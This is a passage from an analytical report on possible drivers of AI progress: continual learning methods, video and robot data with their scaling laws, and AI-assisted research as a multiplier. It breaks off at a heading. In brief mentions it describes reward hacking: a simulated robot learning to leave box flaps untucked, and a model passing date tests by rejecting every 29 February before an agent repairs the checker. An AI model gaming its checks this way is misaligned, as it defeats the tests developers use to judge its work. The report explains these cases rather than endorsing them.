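| Second round of training | a | b | Express (true price $10) | Ordinary (true price $9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary parcels only | 9 | 5 | $14 | $9 |
| Replay | 9 | 1 | $10 | $9 |
| Penalty on changing weights | 7 | 5 | $12 | $7 |
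| Added weight for ordinary parcels | 5 | 5 | $10 | $9 |

Replay mixes some of the old express parcels into the new training. It works well here, but the developer has to store the old data and keep paying to train on it.

The best-known penalty method is elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind published in 2017. It slows changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Both weights mattered for express parcels, so the penalty pulls both towards 5. If the penalty is as strong as the pull of the new price, a stops at 7 and both predictions are wrong by $2. The method penalizes changes to each weight separately, so it doesn't account for how lowering b would have allowed a to rise further.

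Added capacity leaves a and b unchanged and gives ordinary parcels a third weight, which training sets to 4. The model now gets both prices right, but it has to distinguish the two kinds of parcel, and it grows with every new task. A popular version for language models is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the news site Transformer, LoRA handles small updates well but not large changes in skill. The article also mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more.

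### Three years of work in one context

A model can also learn without changing its weights. If its context contains twenty past parcels and their prices, it can often predict the next price. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel argues against relying on this, but he first gives the case for it. People often say that a new employee isn't worth their salary for the first six months, so a model that could hold six months of work in its context might learn the job the same way.

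If a worker takes in 40,000 tokens a day, or about 30,000 words, that adds up to 7.3 million tokens in six months and about 44 million in three years. Transformer puts the longest context windows at 1 to 2 million tokens. Six months of tokens is only about four to seven times what those windows can hold, and three years is 22 to 44 times.

The computation and memory that a long context requires are a bigger obstacle than the limit on its length. With full attention, the standard design, a model compares each new token with every earlier one. Going from 1 million to 44 million tokens multiplies the computation by 44 for each new token and by about 1,900 for reading the whole context. Systems avoid rereading by storing intermediate results for every token. If those take 100 kilobytes per token, a plausible figure that varies a lot with the model's design, the 44 million tokens from three years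 of work take 4.4 terabytes. That would fill the memory of 31 Nvidia H200 chips for a single worker.

Written notes take up much less context. An agent that writes 500 tokens of notes a day would have about 550,000 after three years, which fits in a window of 1 million. It could also keep the notes in a database and retrieve only the relevant ones. Products already do something like this. As Transformer explains, when Claude seems to remember a user, it is reading stored text, and its weights haven't changed.

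Some commentators think a long context will be enough. Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, also quoted there, thinks models could transform the world without continual learning.

In August 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Both expected success, but their statements are compatible with either longer contexts or changing weights. Ilya Sutskever, however, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck.

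### What notes and long contexts lose

Notes have to leave things out, and an agent may not know in advance which details it will need later. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a paper on agents whose weights stay fixed, cites a measurement by Zahn and Chana in which compressing the context lost 60% of its facts. Compression also silently dropped rules about how the agent should behave. If a client said in March never to email the finance director, a summary written in June could easily omit that instruction.

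Retrieval gets worse as the store grows. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes how outdated documents come to dominate the results and poor entries pile up. An agent therefore needs a way to delete notes as well as write them.

Notes may not transfer well to a new model either. *Learning on the Job* also cites the MemCollab project, which found that giving one model another's notes can make it do worse than having no notes, because the notes contain habits that suit only the model that wrote them. That matters to a company that switches to a stronger model every few months. But fine-tuned weights don't work with a new base model at all, so a company that had stored its experience in weights would have to train again from its records.

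A longer context doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) notes that several tasks in one context can interfere with each other even though the weights don't change. A model trained on short contexts may also get worse when used on long ones, according to a remark by Amodei that Patel quotes. Patel takes this as a hint that skills from short RL tasks don't fully carry over to long ones, though he says he may be reading too much into it.

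If he is right, a model may have to train on attempts of similar length to use 44 million tokens well. Lambert thinks the next generation of RL tasks may reach that length, though each attempt would give the model very little to learn from.

### The argument for changing the weights

Patel argues that a store of past text cannot keep growing with every user, and that people instead learn by compressing experience, which he thinks helps them generalise. In the parcel example, a context with a thousand past prices contains everything needed to predict the next one, but the model has to work out the rule again each time. Weights of 9 and 1 store the rule, and every copy of the model can use them.

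The argument for learning in the weights is more convincing for knowledge that many users share than for knowledge of one employer's private affairs. Copies of a model in a thousand offices could each learn a better way to prepare a tax return, but only an update to the shared weights would combine what they learned. The names of one firm's clients are better kept in that firm's notes.

In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed describe their new company, Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. Their main argument, which they call the "big world hypothesis", is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations will always need updating. They also call synthetic data a big mistake. Their long-term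 target is a system with a trillion parameters that keeps learning on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses.

The hypothesis is a good reason to expect a model that stops adapting to fall behind. It doesn't show that the adaptation must happen in the weights, since an agent with good notes also adapts to a changing world.

Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm he and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Networks that train on a long series of tasks gradually lose the ability to learn new ones, because many of their units stop contributing anything useful. Continual backpropagation keeps resetting a small share of the least useful units to new random values. In the published experiments this kept networks learning, but those networks classified images or controlled simulated robots and were tiny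 compared with language models. The experiments also mainly tested whether networks could still learn new tasks, and solving that problem doesn't guarantee that they will remember old ones.

### Weights that change while the model reads

Several newer methods update part of a language model's weights as it reads. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), the model reads a long document in blocks of about 1,000 tokens, predicting each token as it goes. At the end of each block, it takes one training step on its prediction errors, which updates some of the layers in the last quarter of the network. It then reads the next block with the updated weights. The model can attend directly only to the last 8,000 tokens, so it retains older information only if the training steps stored it in the weights.

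An ordinary model is bad at this because its weights were not trained to change during use. Tandon and colleagues therefore run the same block-by-block updates on each training document during pretraining, and choose starting weights that predict well after the updates. In a toy model without attention, the updates barely helped without this preparation, but with it the model performed almost as well as one with full attention.

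The 3-billion-parameter model kept pace with full attention in predicting text as contexts grew to 128,000 tokens, and processed a context of that length 2.7 times faster. But it was bad at exact recall. It found a short passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. Training was also 3.4 times slower on documents of 8,000 tokens, the length at which most pretraining takes place.

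The memory's fixed size makes it attractive for long use. In a 760-million-parameter version, the part that changes has 88 million numbers, or about 176 megabytes at 16-bit precision, however much the model reads. But at the worker's 40,000 tokens a day, 128,000 tokens is only about three days' worth, so the experiment doesn't show how much the memory would retain from three years.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, describes a standard language model as having only two speeds of memory. Its attention memory changes with every token, while its trained weights stay fixed. The paper's design, Hope, adds layers that update at different intervals. In a hypothetical case where one layer updates every 16 tokens and another every 2,000, a 100,000-token document would change the first 6,250 times and the second 50 times. The fast layer adapts quickly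 but soon overwrites what it learned, while the slow layer retains information longer and can help restore some of what the fast one lost.

In the most relevant test, a model had to learn two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in its context and then translate them into English. When an ordinary model learned them one after the other, its scores fell almost to the level it reached from pretraining alone. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the scores the ordinary model got when it learned only one of the languages.

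Behrouz and colleagues also adapted Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and had them learn sets of text categories in sequence. The adapted models beat both plain in-context learning and elastic weight consolidation. The models trained from scratch had only 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The larger of these averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4% for a standard model of the same size.

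Hope also struggled with exact recall when it completely replaced attention. It found the right one of several similar entries in 16,000 tokens 14.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% for a standard model. A version that kept attention did about as well as the standard model. On another test, a fine-tuned Hope maintained its performance up to 10 million tokens, but the team warns that small models, including Hope, can do much worse without fine-tuning for the task.

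The team also argues that if a model's updates disappear when the context does, they are a form of in-context learning, even though they change weights. By that standard, Tandon's method reduces the computation needed for long contexts but doesn't let a model carry what it learned from one conversation to the next. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) builds on Hope by adding "sleep" phases that consolidate memories, which is closer to lasting learning.

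### Permanent updates

Self-adapting language models, or SEAL, do change their weights for good. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write its own study material:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of implications. From the parcel prices, for instance, it might write "Express costs $1 more than ordinary post."
2. The system fine-tunes the model on the passage and the list, using LoRA.
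3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. RL rewards the lists that led to the best answers, so the model gets better at writing them.

Qwen2.5-7B, the 7-billion-parameter model used in the test, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any update and only 33.5% after training on the raw passages. Adding lists the model wrote itself to the training data raised the score to 39.7%. After two rounds of RL, the score reached 47.0%, slightly higher than with lists written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

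Context still looks better for this job. The researchers chose passages that the model could fully understand when it read them, but it answered fewer than half the questions when it relied on its updated weights. As it went through more passages, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell. Each trial update took 30 to 45 seconds, and one round of RL used 250 of them, which would take two to three hours if they ran one at a time.

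A 2026 successor, *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, rewards the model for learning the current text and penalises it for forgetting earlier texts. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught Qwen3 models twenty facts in a row. Varied examples of a fact helped the models answer new questions about it more than repeating the same wording did, which fits SEAL's result that raw passages teach very little.

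Self-distillation combines learning in context with learning in the weights. In the original method, one copy of the model produces an answer with a worked example in its context. Training then teaches the same model to give that answer without the example, which stores in the weights what the model learned from the context. If this worked reliably, a model could learn something from a long context first and then retain it in its weights.

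### The methods side by side

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), by researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere, put eight methods through the same tests. Most of the tests used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with its reasoning mode off. No method did well at everything:

| What changed over time | Did best | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated kinds of task, one after another | Self-distillation | Rewriting the prompt |
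| Facts on Wikipedia, month by month | RL | Self-distillation |
| Weak signals in company reports, year by year | Self-distillation | RL and rewriting the prompt |

In the first test, an optimiser raised the model's score on finance questions by almost 40% by rewriting its prompt, then lost nearly all of that gain when the tasks switched to biology. Self-distillation learned more slowly, but it was the only method reported to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

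In the Wikipedia test, models had to learn facts that had changed while retaining those that hadn't. Self-distillation halved the model's score on unchanged facts, from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. It used the model's previous version as the teacher, which helped preserve skills but made outdated beliefs harder to replace. RL did best in this test among the methods that change the weights, but it averaged only 1.6 points above the untrained model.

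The company reports gave only a weak indication of whether a share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on later years, compared with 50% for guessing, but this figure is probably noisy because few later years remained to test on by then. RL got worse because its rewards were often right or wrong by luck.

In the last test, the closest to ordinary work, an agent carried out linked actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A written playbook that grew with experience raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a stronger agent's successful attempts raised its success on such chains from zero to 40.0%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the models differed in size and only the smaller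 one learned from a stronger agent. On ten-step chains, the fine-tuned model succeeded only 6.7% of the time.

The comparison puts notes at somewhat of a disadvantage. The prompt optimiser had to fit everything it learned into one prompt, so advice about biology could crowd out advice about finance. An agent that kept a separate file for each job and retrieved the right one might have avoided most of the forgetting, but none of the eight methods did this. The self-distillation method was also modified so that its teacher didn't see worked examples. Ten steps in Gmail is also very different from weeks on a job, where an agent would have to work out for itself which experiences were worth keeping.

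### Using both

Most of the evidence favours using context for exact details, such as a passkey or a client's instruction. Weights seem better for general skills, but the published gains are small and come from small models. *Position* (2026), a paper on agents with modular memory, proposes combining the two, with working memory and long-term memory for everyday learning and infrequent updates to the weights. Transformer describes a similar arrangement in the human brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex changes slowly.

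How often a company can update a model's weights depends partly on testing. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told the company's own publication that people trust current models because their weights stay the same, so something that worked yesterday should work today. A model that kept learning could behave differently for each user, which he says raises problems of security and consistency. Cursor has one new model to check every five hours, but a laboratory that updated a separate model every night for each of 1,000 companies would have 1,000 to check by morning.

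Mistakes are also easier to correct in notes than in weights. If an agent wrongly writes down that express post costs $14, somebody can find the line and change it. If training has put the same error into billions of weights, somebody has to notice the wrong price, and correcting it may disturb something else the model has learned.

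## Can video, world models and robot data become a new source of scaling?

Models have so far learned almost entirely from text and code, and several groups want to add experience of the physical world. A developer could pretrain on video much as it does on text, use a model that predicts video as a simulator where agents practise, or record people and robots handling objects and train robots on the recordings. The strongest results so far are in robotics, so it is hard to tell how any of this would affect a model that writes code or contracts.

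### Pretraining on video

There is easily enough video to make up for a shortage of text. YouTube has said that its users upload more than 500 hours a minute, or about 263 million hours a year. If a model samples one frame a second and turns each frame into 250 tokens, a year of uploads comes to about 237 trillion tokens. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) quotes an Epoch AI estimate of around 300 trillion tokens for all good, accessible text.

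Most of the video tokens would be redundant, though, since each frame looks much like the one before it. In an hour-long lecture, the speaker says perhaps 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens, while the frames take up 900,000 tokens. A developer who wants the content of the lecture can train on the transcript.

Frames are worth the trouble only if they teach things that transcripts leave out. A model that predicts what happens after a glass slides off a table has to learn something about falling and breaking. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, asked whether this gives a model general visual skills, as predicting text gave language models general language skills. The team, at Google DeepMind, gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a picture and a written instruction, then scored the eight-second video it produced. In one test the model had to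 slide a red circle through a maze to a green one, and a program checked whether the circle crossed a wall. Nobody had trained Veo 3 for these tasks:

| Task | Veo 3, best of ten attempts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Solving 5×5 mazes | 78% | 14% (Veo 2) |
| Lining up the right number of animals | up to 93% | about chance (Veo 2) |
| Separating the objects in a photograph (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.73 (Google's image editor Nano Banana) |
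| Outlining edges (0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.90 (best specialised model) |

Veo 3's gains over Veo 2 came quickly, as Google announced the two models only about six months apart. But a best-of-ten score overstates how reliably the model solves mazes. If every maze were equally hard, a model with a 14% chance of success on each attempt would solve 78% of mazes within ten tries, and a user would still have to find the correct video among the ten. Veo 3 also did worse than guessing on visual analogies in which a shape is mirrored or rotated.

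Google's interface makes the results harder to interpret, because a language model rewrites each instruction before the video model receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes from the image alone. When given the mazes as text, Gemini beat Veo 3 on small ones but did worse on larger ones. So a language model can do some apparently visual reasoning well from a text description of the scene.

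Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) learns from video by predicting an abstract description of the hidden parts of a clip, rather than generating the missing video. This means it doesn't have to guess details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. After training on over a million hours of internet video, it correctly identified the motion in short clips 77.3% of the time, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). That is a good result in computer vision, but the test doesn't measure abilities beyond vision.

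### Worlds to practise in

An agent can plan with a world model by predicting the results of many possible movements, making the one predicted to end closest to the goal, and repeating the process from the new scene. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on ordinary video, then turned it into such a model with only 62 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, about one hour for every 16,000 hours of video. A robot using the model could then pick up and move objects in places that were not in its training data, as long as somebody supplied the intermediate goals.

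A more ambitious use of world models is to train robots in them. RL needs many attempts from the same starting point, which a laboratory can arrange with a copied website but not with a real kitchen. A world model could restart the same simulated kitchen a thousand times. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can move through in real time, but the scene stays consistent for only a few minutes. *DreamDojo* (2026) presents a world model for robots, trained on 44,000 hours of first-person video. The model predicts what a robot's camera would see, at about 11 frames a second, for as long as the user wants.

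This takes far more computation than copying software, because a world model has to compute every frame. At DreamDojo's frame rate, 64 five-minute attempts at one task require about 208,000 frames.

A copied code repository also behaves exactly like the original, while a world model only resembles reality. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, from the robotics newsletter Topic Queue, describes GAUGE, a benchmark that compares simulations with measured motion. Six video models could produce paths of the right general shape but got accelerations, momentum transfer and the timing of oscillations wrong. An agent trained in such a model would learn the model's mistakes. If a simulated box stays shut without its flaps tucked in, RL rewards the robot for leaving them out, a form of reward hacking that exploits errors in the simulated physics.

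Physics engines, the hand-written simulators that roboticists already use, have the same problem. GAUGE tested three on 14 kinds of task, and none was accurate on all of them. The largest errors involved sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft objects that change shape. To be useful, a learned simulator therefore only has to be better than the engine at a given task.

Training in a world model also requires a way to judge whether the imagined robot succeeded. RynnValue, also covered by Topic Queue, trained a model to predict from a video frame how much time remains until the task is finished. The labels come from the video's timestamps, so the team could use over 7,000 hours of video without paying people to grade it. Using the model's predictions as the reward during practice raised the success rate of real robots from 52.5% to 72.5%. The model is still a learned grader, so it probably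 has the same problems as learned graders in software environments.

Published scores for world models also deserve some suspicion. LeWorldModel, a planning model from a team that includes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, came with two descriptions of how to test it. An outside programmer tested the same saved model both ways, and it scored 84% under one and 14% under the other. Changing only how the test set the goal lowered the score to 8%.

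### What video leaves out

Text is unusually convenient to train on because it already contains the tokens a language model has to learn to produce. A model can learn to predict the next frame from video, but a robot has to produce motor commands, which video doesn't contain. A film of someone opening a jar doesn't record how hard they gripped it or the angle of each finger joint, and the lid may hide half the fingers.

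Robot companies have traditionally collected the missing numbers by teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and joint positions. The model then learns to imitate the recorded movements. Potter says this is hard to scale because every hour of recording needs a robot and an operator, the operator often can't feel what the robot is touching, and, as he understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

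So companies have begun to record people instead. Apple's headset measures the position of every finger joint, and *EgoDex* (2025) used it to record 829 hours of people handling objects on tables. Generalist, a robotics start-up, uses cheap wearable devices. Xiaomi (2026) pretrained its Xiaomi-Robotics-1 model on recordings from hand-held grippers. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA project, started with ordinary first-person video, used existing software to estimate how the camera and 21 points on each hand moved, and converted the hand movements into joint angles for a particular robot hand. In DreamDojo, the model infers "latent actions", numbers that summarise what changed between one frame and the next.

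Dyna Robotics (2026) has the largest collection. The company says in a press release that its DYNA-2 model learned from over a million hours of human video alone and needed no scarce action data. This is a bit misleading because, according to Topic Queue, the company tracked hands in the footage and derived approximate action labels from wrist positions and grasps.

| Collection | Hours | Source of the actions |
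|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's own robots | 7,200 | Robot sensors |
| EgoScale | 20,854 | Mostly estimates from video |
| DreamDojo | 44,000 | Inferred by the model |
| Xiaomi's hand-held grippers | 100,000 | The recording device |
| Generalist's GEN-1 | over 500,000 | Wearable devices |
| DYNA-2 | over 1,000,000 | Estimates from video |

By these figures, YouTube receives more video in four days than the largest of these collections contains, and more in fifteen minutes than Xiaomi's robots recorded in total. Most of that video doesn't show hands at work from the worker's point of view, so the usable amount is much smaller, but nobody seems to have a good estimate of it.

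### Scaling laws for robots

Generalist claimed the first robotics scaling law in November 2025. This isn't quite right, since *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) had already reported that robot models improve steadily with scale, but Generalist had far more data. Its post, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, says that after 270,000 hours of pretraining data, the error on a new task followed

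L(D) = (D꜀ / D)^α

where D is the amount of pretraining data and D꜀ and α are constants fitted for each task. If α were 0.1 (an invented value), ten times the data would reduce the error by about 21%. Model size mattered too. A model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept absorbing data.

L is the error in predicting the next movement, and a buyer cares whether the robot finishes the job. Zheng, Niu and colleagues measured both. They pretrained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video, gave each the same small set of robot demonstrations, and tested them on five fiddly tasks such as separating one card from a deck. The average completion score, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The prediction error fell along a nearly perfect line:

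L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln D

The formula can't be right as printed, with natural logarithms, because it gives a negative squared error above about 3,000 hours. Base-10 logarithms were probably intended, and they give an error of 0.015 at 1,000 hours and 0.011 at 20,000. The completion score can't keep rising in a straight line for long either, because it would reach its maximum of 1 at around 170,000 hours.

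DYNA-2 covers a much wider range. With robot training held constant, the success rate on 14 tasks was 20% after 1,000 hours of human video, 28% after 10,000, 45% after 100,000 and 53% after a million, an average gain of 11 points per tenfold increase. The press release features a rise from 20% to between 80% and 90%, which Topic Queue traces to a single manufacturing task. Another task, turning a key in a lockbox, stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and jumped to 90% at a million. If the lockbox is one of the 14 tasks, as it seems to be, it accounts for more than 6 of the 8 points gained between 100,000 and a million hours. Dyna chose and scored these tests itself and hasn't released the model.

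The Chinese retailer JD reports a similar pattern over a shorter range. It pretrained *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026) on 10% to 100% of its own data, about 5,300 to 53,000 hours, and saw no levelling off. Several companies have now found this separately, which makes it easier to believe than any one announcement. Xiaomi has done the most to let others check, by publishing its model and test scripts.

Generalist's latest results are the most impressive, but scale alone probably didn't produce them. Its post on GEN-1, from April 2026, reports these success rates:

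| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Each GEN-1 result needed only about an hour of robot data. GEN-1 had less than twice as much pretraining data as GEN-0, an increase of under 0.3 orders of magnitude. At Dyna's slope, that would give a gain of about 3 points, but Generalist got 35. Generalist also changed the pretraining method, added RL and human guidance, and improved how the model runs, so these changes must account for much of the difference. Generalist says that not every task it tried reached 99%.

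Learning from experience seems to matter most for speed. People are slow at steering robots, and a model that only imitates them will be slow too. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with roughly 34 for GEN-0, and Generalist credits this partly to the model learning from its own attempts. Physical Intelligence, a rival start-up, also trained its π*0.6 model on the model's own attempts, with people stepping in to correct it, but Generalist says π*0.6 took about as long as GEN-0 on a similar box. This kind of practice happens on real robots in real time, which limits how much of it a company can do.

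In August 2026 Generalist introduced GEN-1.5, which can attempt a task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its weights. *Il robot impara gesti osservando per pochi secondi* (Bai, 2026), an article on an Italian technology site, reports an average success rate of 59% on ten tasks, or 83% after brief training on five minutes of data. Generalist says it did nothing to encourage this ability and can't fully explain it. GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its context also came out of pretraining, so this may be the best sign yet that robot models are developing the way language models did.

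How long that can continue depends on the supply of data. Generalist's collection grew from 270,000 hours to over 500,000 in five months, a rate of more than fourfold a year. At the 10,000 hours a week it reported in November, the collection would only double over the following year, so Generalist has to keep collecting faster to sustain that rate. Even if data grew fourfold a year, a gain of 11 points per tenfold increase would add less than 7 points a year on tasks like Dyna's. The gain may be smaller if the extra hours repeat the same activities. Generalist found that quality and diversity mattered more than volume, and Zheng, Niu and colleagues cite a study in which extra demonstrations soon stopped helping while new objects and surroundings kept helping.

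### LeCun's case

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that scaling language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In his talks he compares them with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the child's eyes take in 2 megabytes a second, the child has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much data as all the text that the largest models train on. He concludes that text is too limited a source and that a machine has to learn how the world works mainly by watching it and acting in it.

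He also objects to how language models learn. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains his alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the design behind V-JEPA 2. An agent with such a model could simulate its options before acting, so it would need much less trial and error. The article compares the roughly 50 hours of practice its writer needed to pass a driving test with the more than 200 million miles Waymo's cars have driven. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend such models to abstract cause and effect, so that an agent could plan a product launch in a new market. For now, Transformer notes, simulating before acting works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

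The robot results partly conflict with LeCun's argument that machines lack visual experience. DYNA-2 was trained on about as many hours of video as 60 four-year-olds have been awake in total, yet it fails nearly half of its benchmark tasks. If visual data were what machines lacked, it should do better. LeCun could reply that this proves his other point, about learning efficiently, and DYNA-2 does use the kind of video generation he rejects. But in that case machines need a better way of learning, which more video would not provide.

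Language models have meanwhile kept improving without any of this. An article in Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling them is about to stop working and describes the doubts as mostly a hunch. It also suggests that language models might reach whatever people mean by general intelligence before the alternatives are ready. The argument from bytes also fits poorly with the fact that people blind from birth reason and plan perfectly well with a fraction of the visual input, although they do have touch and a lifetime of acting on things. I don't think LeCun's view has been refuted, since nobody has yet built the system he describes at scale.

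### Would the gains reach other work?

Video would be a general driver of AI progress only if it made models better at tasks like maths, programming or legal work. None of the experiments above tested that. Wiedemer and colleagues measured performance on visual tasks, and the robot companies measured it on robots. Generalist believes physical experience will finally let machines make sense of Wikipedia, but it offers no test of the idea.

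Training on video also leaves less compute for text. In the invented figures from the start, pretraining yields 10 points of capability per tenfold increase in compute, and 6 points a year. If a laboratory keeps its total compute fixed and uses half of it for video, the compute for text falls by 0.3 orders of magnitude. The laboratory gives up 3 points, or six months of progress, so video is worth including only if it adds at least that much on the same general measure.

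Video and robot data seem most likely to help with work done through a screen, where agents often fail because they misread what they see. Learning from video to follow objects and notice changes might help a model make fewer of these mistakes, though a web page looks very different from a kitchen. Neither the ECI nor METR's main chart includes robot tasks, so both measures would barely move if video and robot data transformed warehouses but did nothing for office work.

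## Is AI-assisted research a driver of its own or a multiplier on the others?

AI-assisted research is a multiplier in the growth accounting at the start of this report because it helps developers get more out of the inputs they already have, whereas video and robot data would give them a new input to scale. AI-assisted research would become a driver of its own only if each better model sped up research enough to produce the next one, even with no growth in compute or staff.

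### How the loop works

Suppose a laboratory trains on the date library from earlier, and its model has learned to pass the tests by rejecting every 29 February. A researcher asks a coding agent why the training score is rising while scores on new tasks aren't. The agent reads a few thousand attempts, finds the trick and adds a hidden test for 29 February 2028. It then does small training runs with and without the repaired checker, reports the results and suggests looking for the same gap in other environments. The researcher decides whether that search is worth the compute.

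Here the AI's work made RL more productive. The same agent could write a better filter for web text, which would help pretraining. In both cases, growth accounting attributes the gain to RL or pretraining rather than to AI-assisted research. The next model trains with these improvements and may be better at this kind of work, which would create a feedback loop.

Agents do some parts of research much more than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the work into six phases: deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The company's researchers used agents more in every phase in August than in January, but high-level planning still made up a tiny fraction of the text the agents produced.

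Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) automates one narrow form of the loop. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and an evolutionary search builds on the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists it among systems that improved results on tasks a program can check. Such gains can be small overall. If a piece of code takes 5% of training time and AlphaEvolve makes it run 25% faster, training takes only 1% less time. The gains are also limited because code running at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

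### Labour and compute

Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and chips run the tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes work by both people and AI. If AI multiplies labour by four and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by 4^0.55, or about 2.1 times.

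The formula is fairly optimistic because it lets extra labour make up for missing compute without limit. Suppose instead that a project takes 11 days of work and 9 days of waiting for experiments, and the two can't overlap. Making the work four times faster cuts the project from 20 days to 11.75, a speed-up of only 1.7 times.

| Labour multiplied by | Greenblatt's formula | Fixed waiting time |
|---|---|---|
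| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 2.2 |

If the wait is fixed, even infinitely fast work can't speed the project up more than 2.2 times. The formula gives a speedup of 12.6 times for a hundredfold gain in labour, but that would require each hour of chip time to yield 12.6 times as much progress. Some improvement is plausible, since better researchers run smaller tests and catch bugs before a run starts, but nobody knows how much. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one serious attempt to measure how well labour substitutes for compute was inconclusive.

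Experiments take a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. In August 2026, it restricted work on its Astra model. Compute for RL on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. The teams evidently had many other experiments that they had lacked the compute to run.

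### What the laboratories count

Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Neither figure measures how much faster research went. If writing code takes 30% of a researcher's time (an invented share) and Claude does 80% of it with no time spent on prompting or review, the researcher saves 24% of their time and works about 1.3 times as fast.

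Anthropic's later measure is closer to research itself. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If that 26% needed no human time at all, people would finish the rest in 74% of the time, a speed-up of 1.35 times. At 80% the speed-up would be fivefold, so automating the last part of the work would speed up research far more than automating the first, provided that compute isn't the constraint.

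OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation now uses 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once, and another AI agent judged which tasks had succeeded. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown a lot.

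Spending on agents has risen even faster. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 (*Leading AI companies*) that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month, based on fits that allow the growth rate to change partway through. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use stayed around $150 a day in June and July and reached about $600 by late August. He guesses that the jump came when staff gained access to Astra.

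That growth can't last, because twelve more monthly doublings would take the median researcher's spending from $600 a day to about $2.5 million a day. Spending is an input, so it shows that researchers find agents useful but is weak evidence of how much more research they produce.

### Tests from outside

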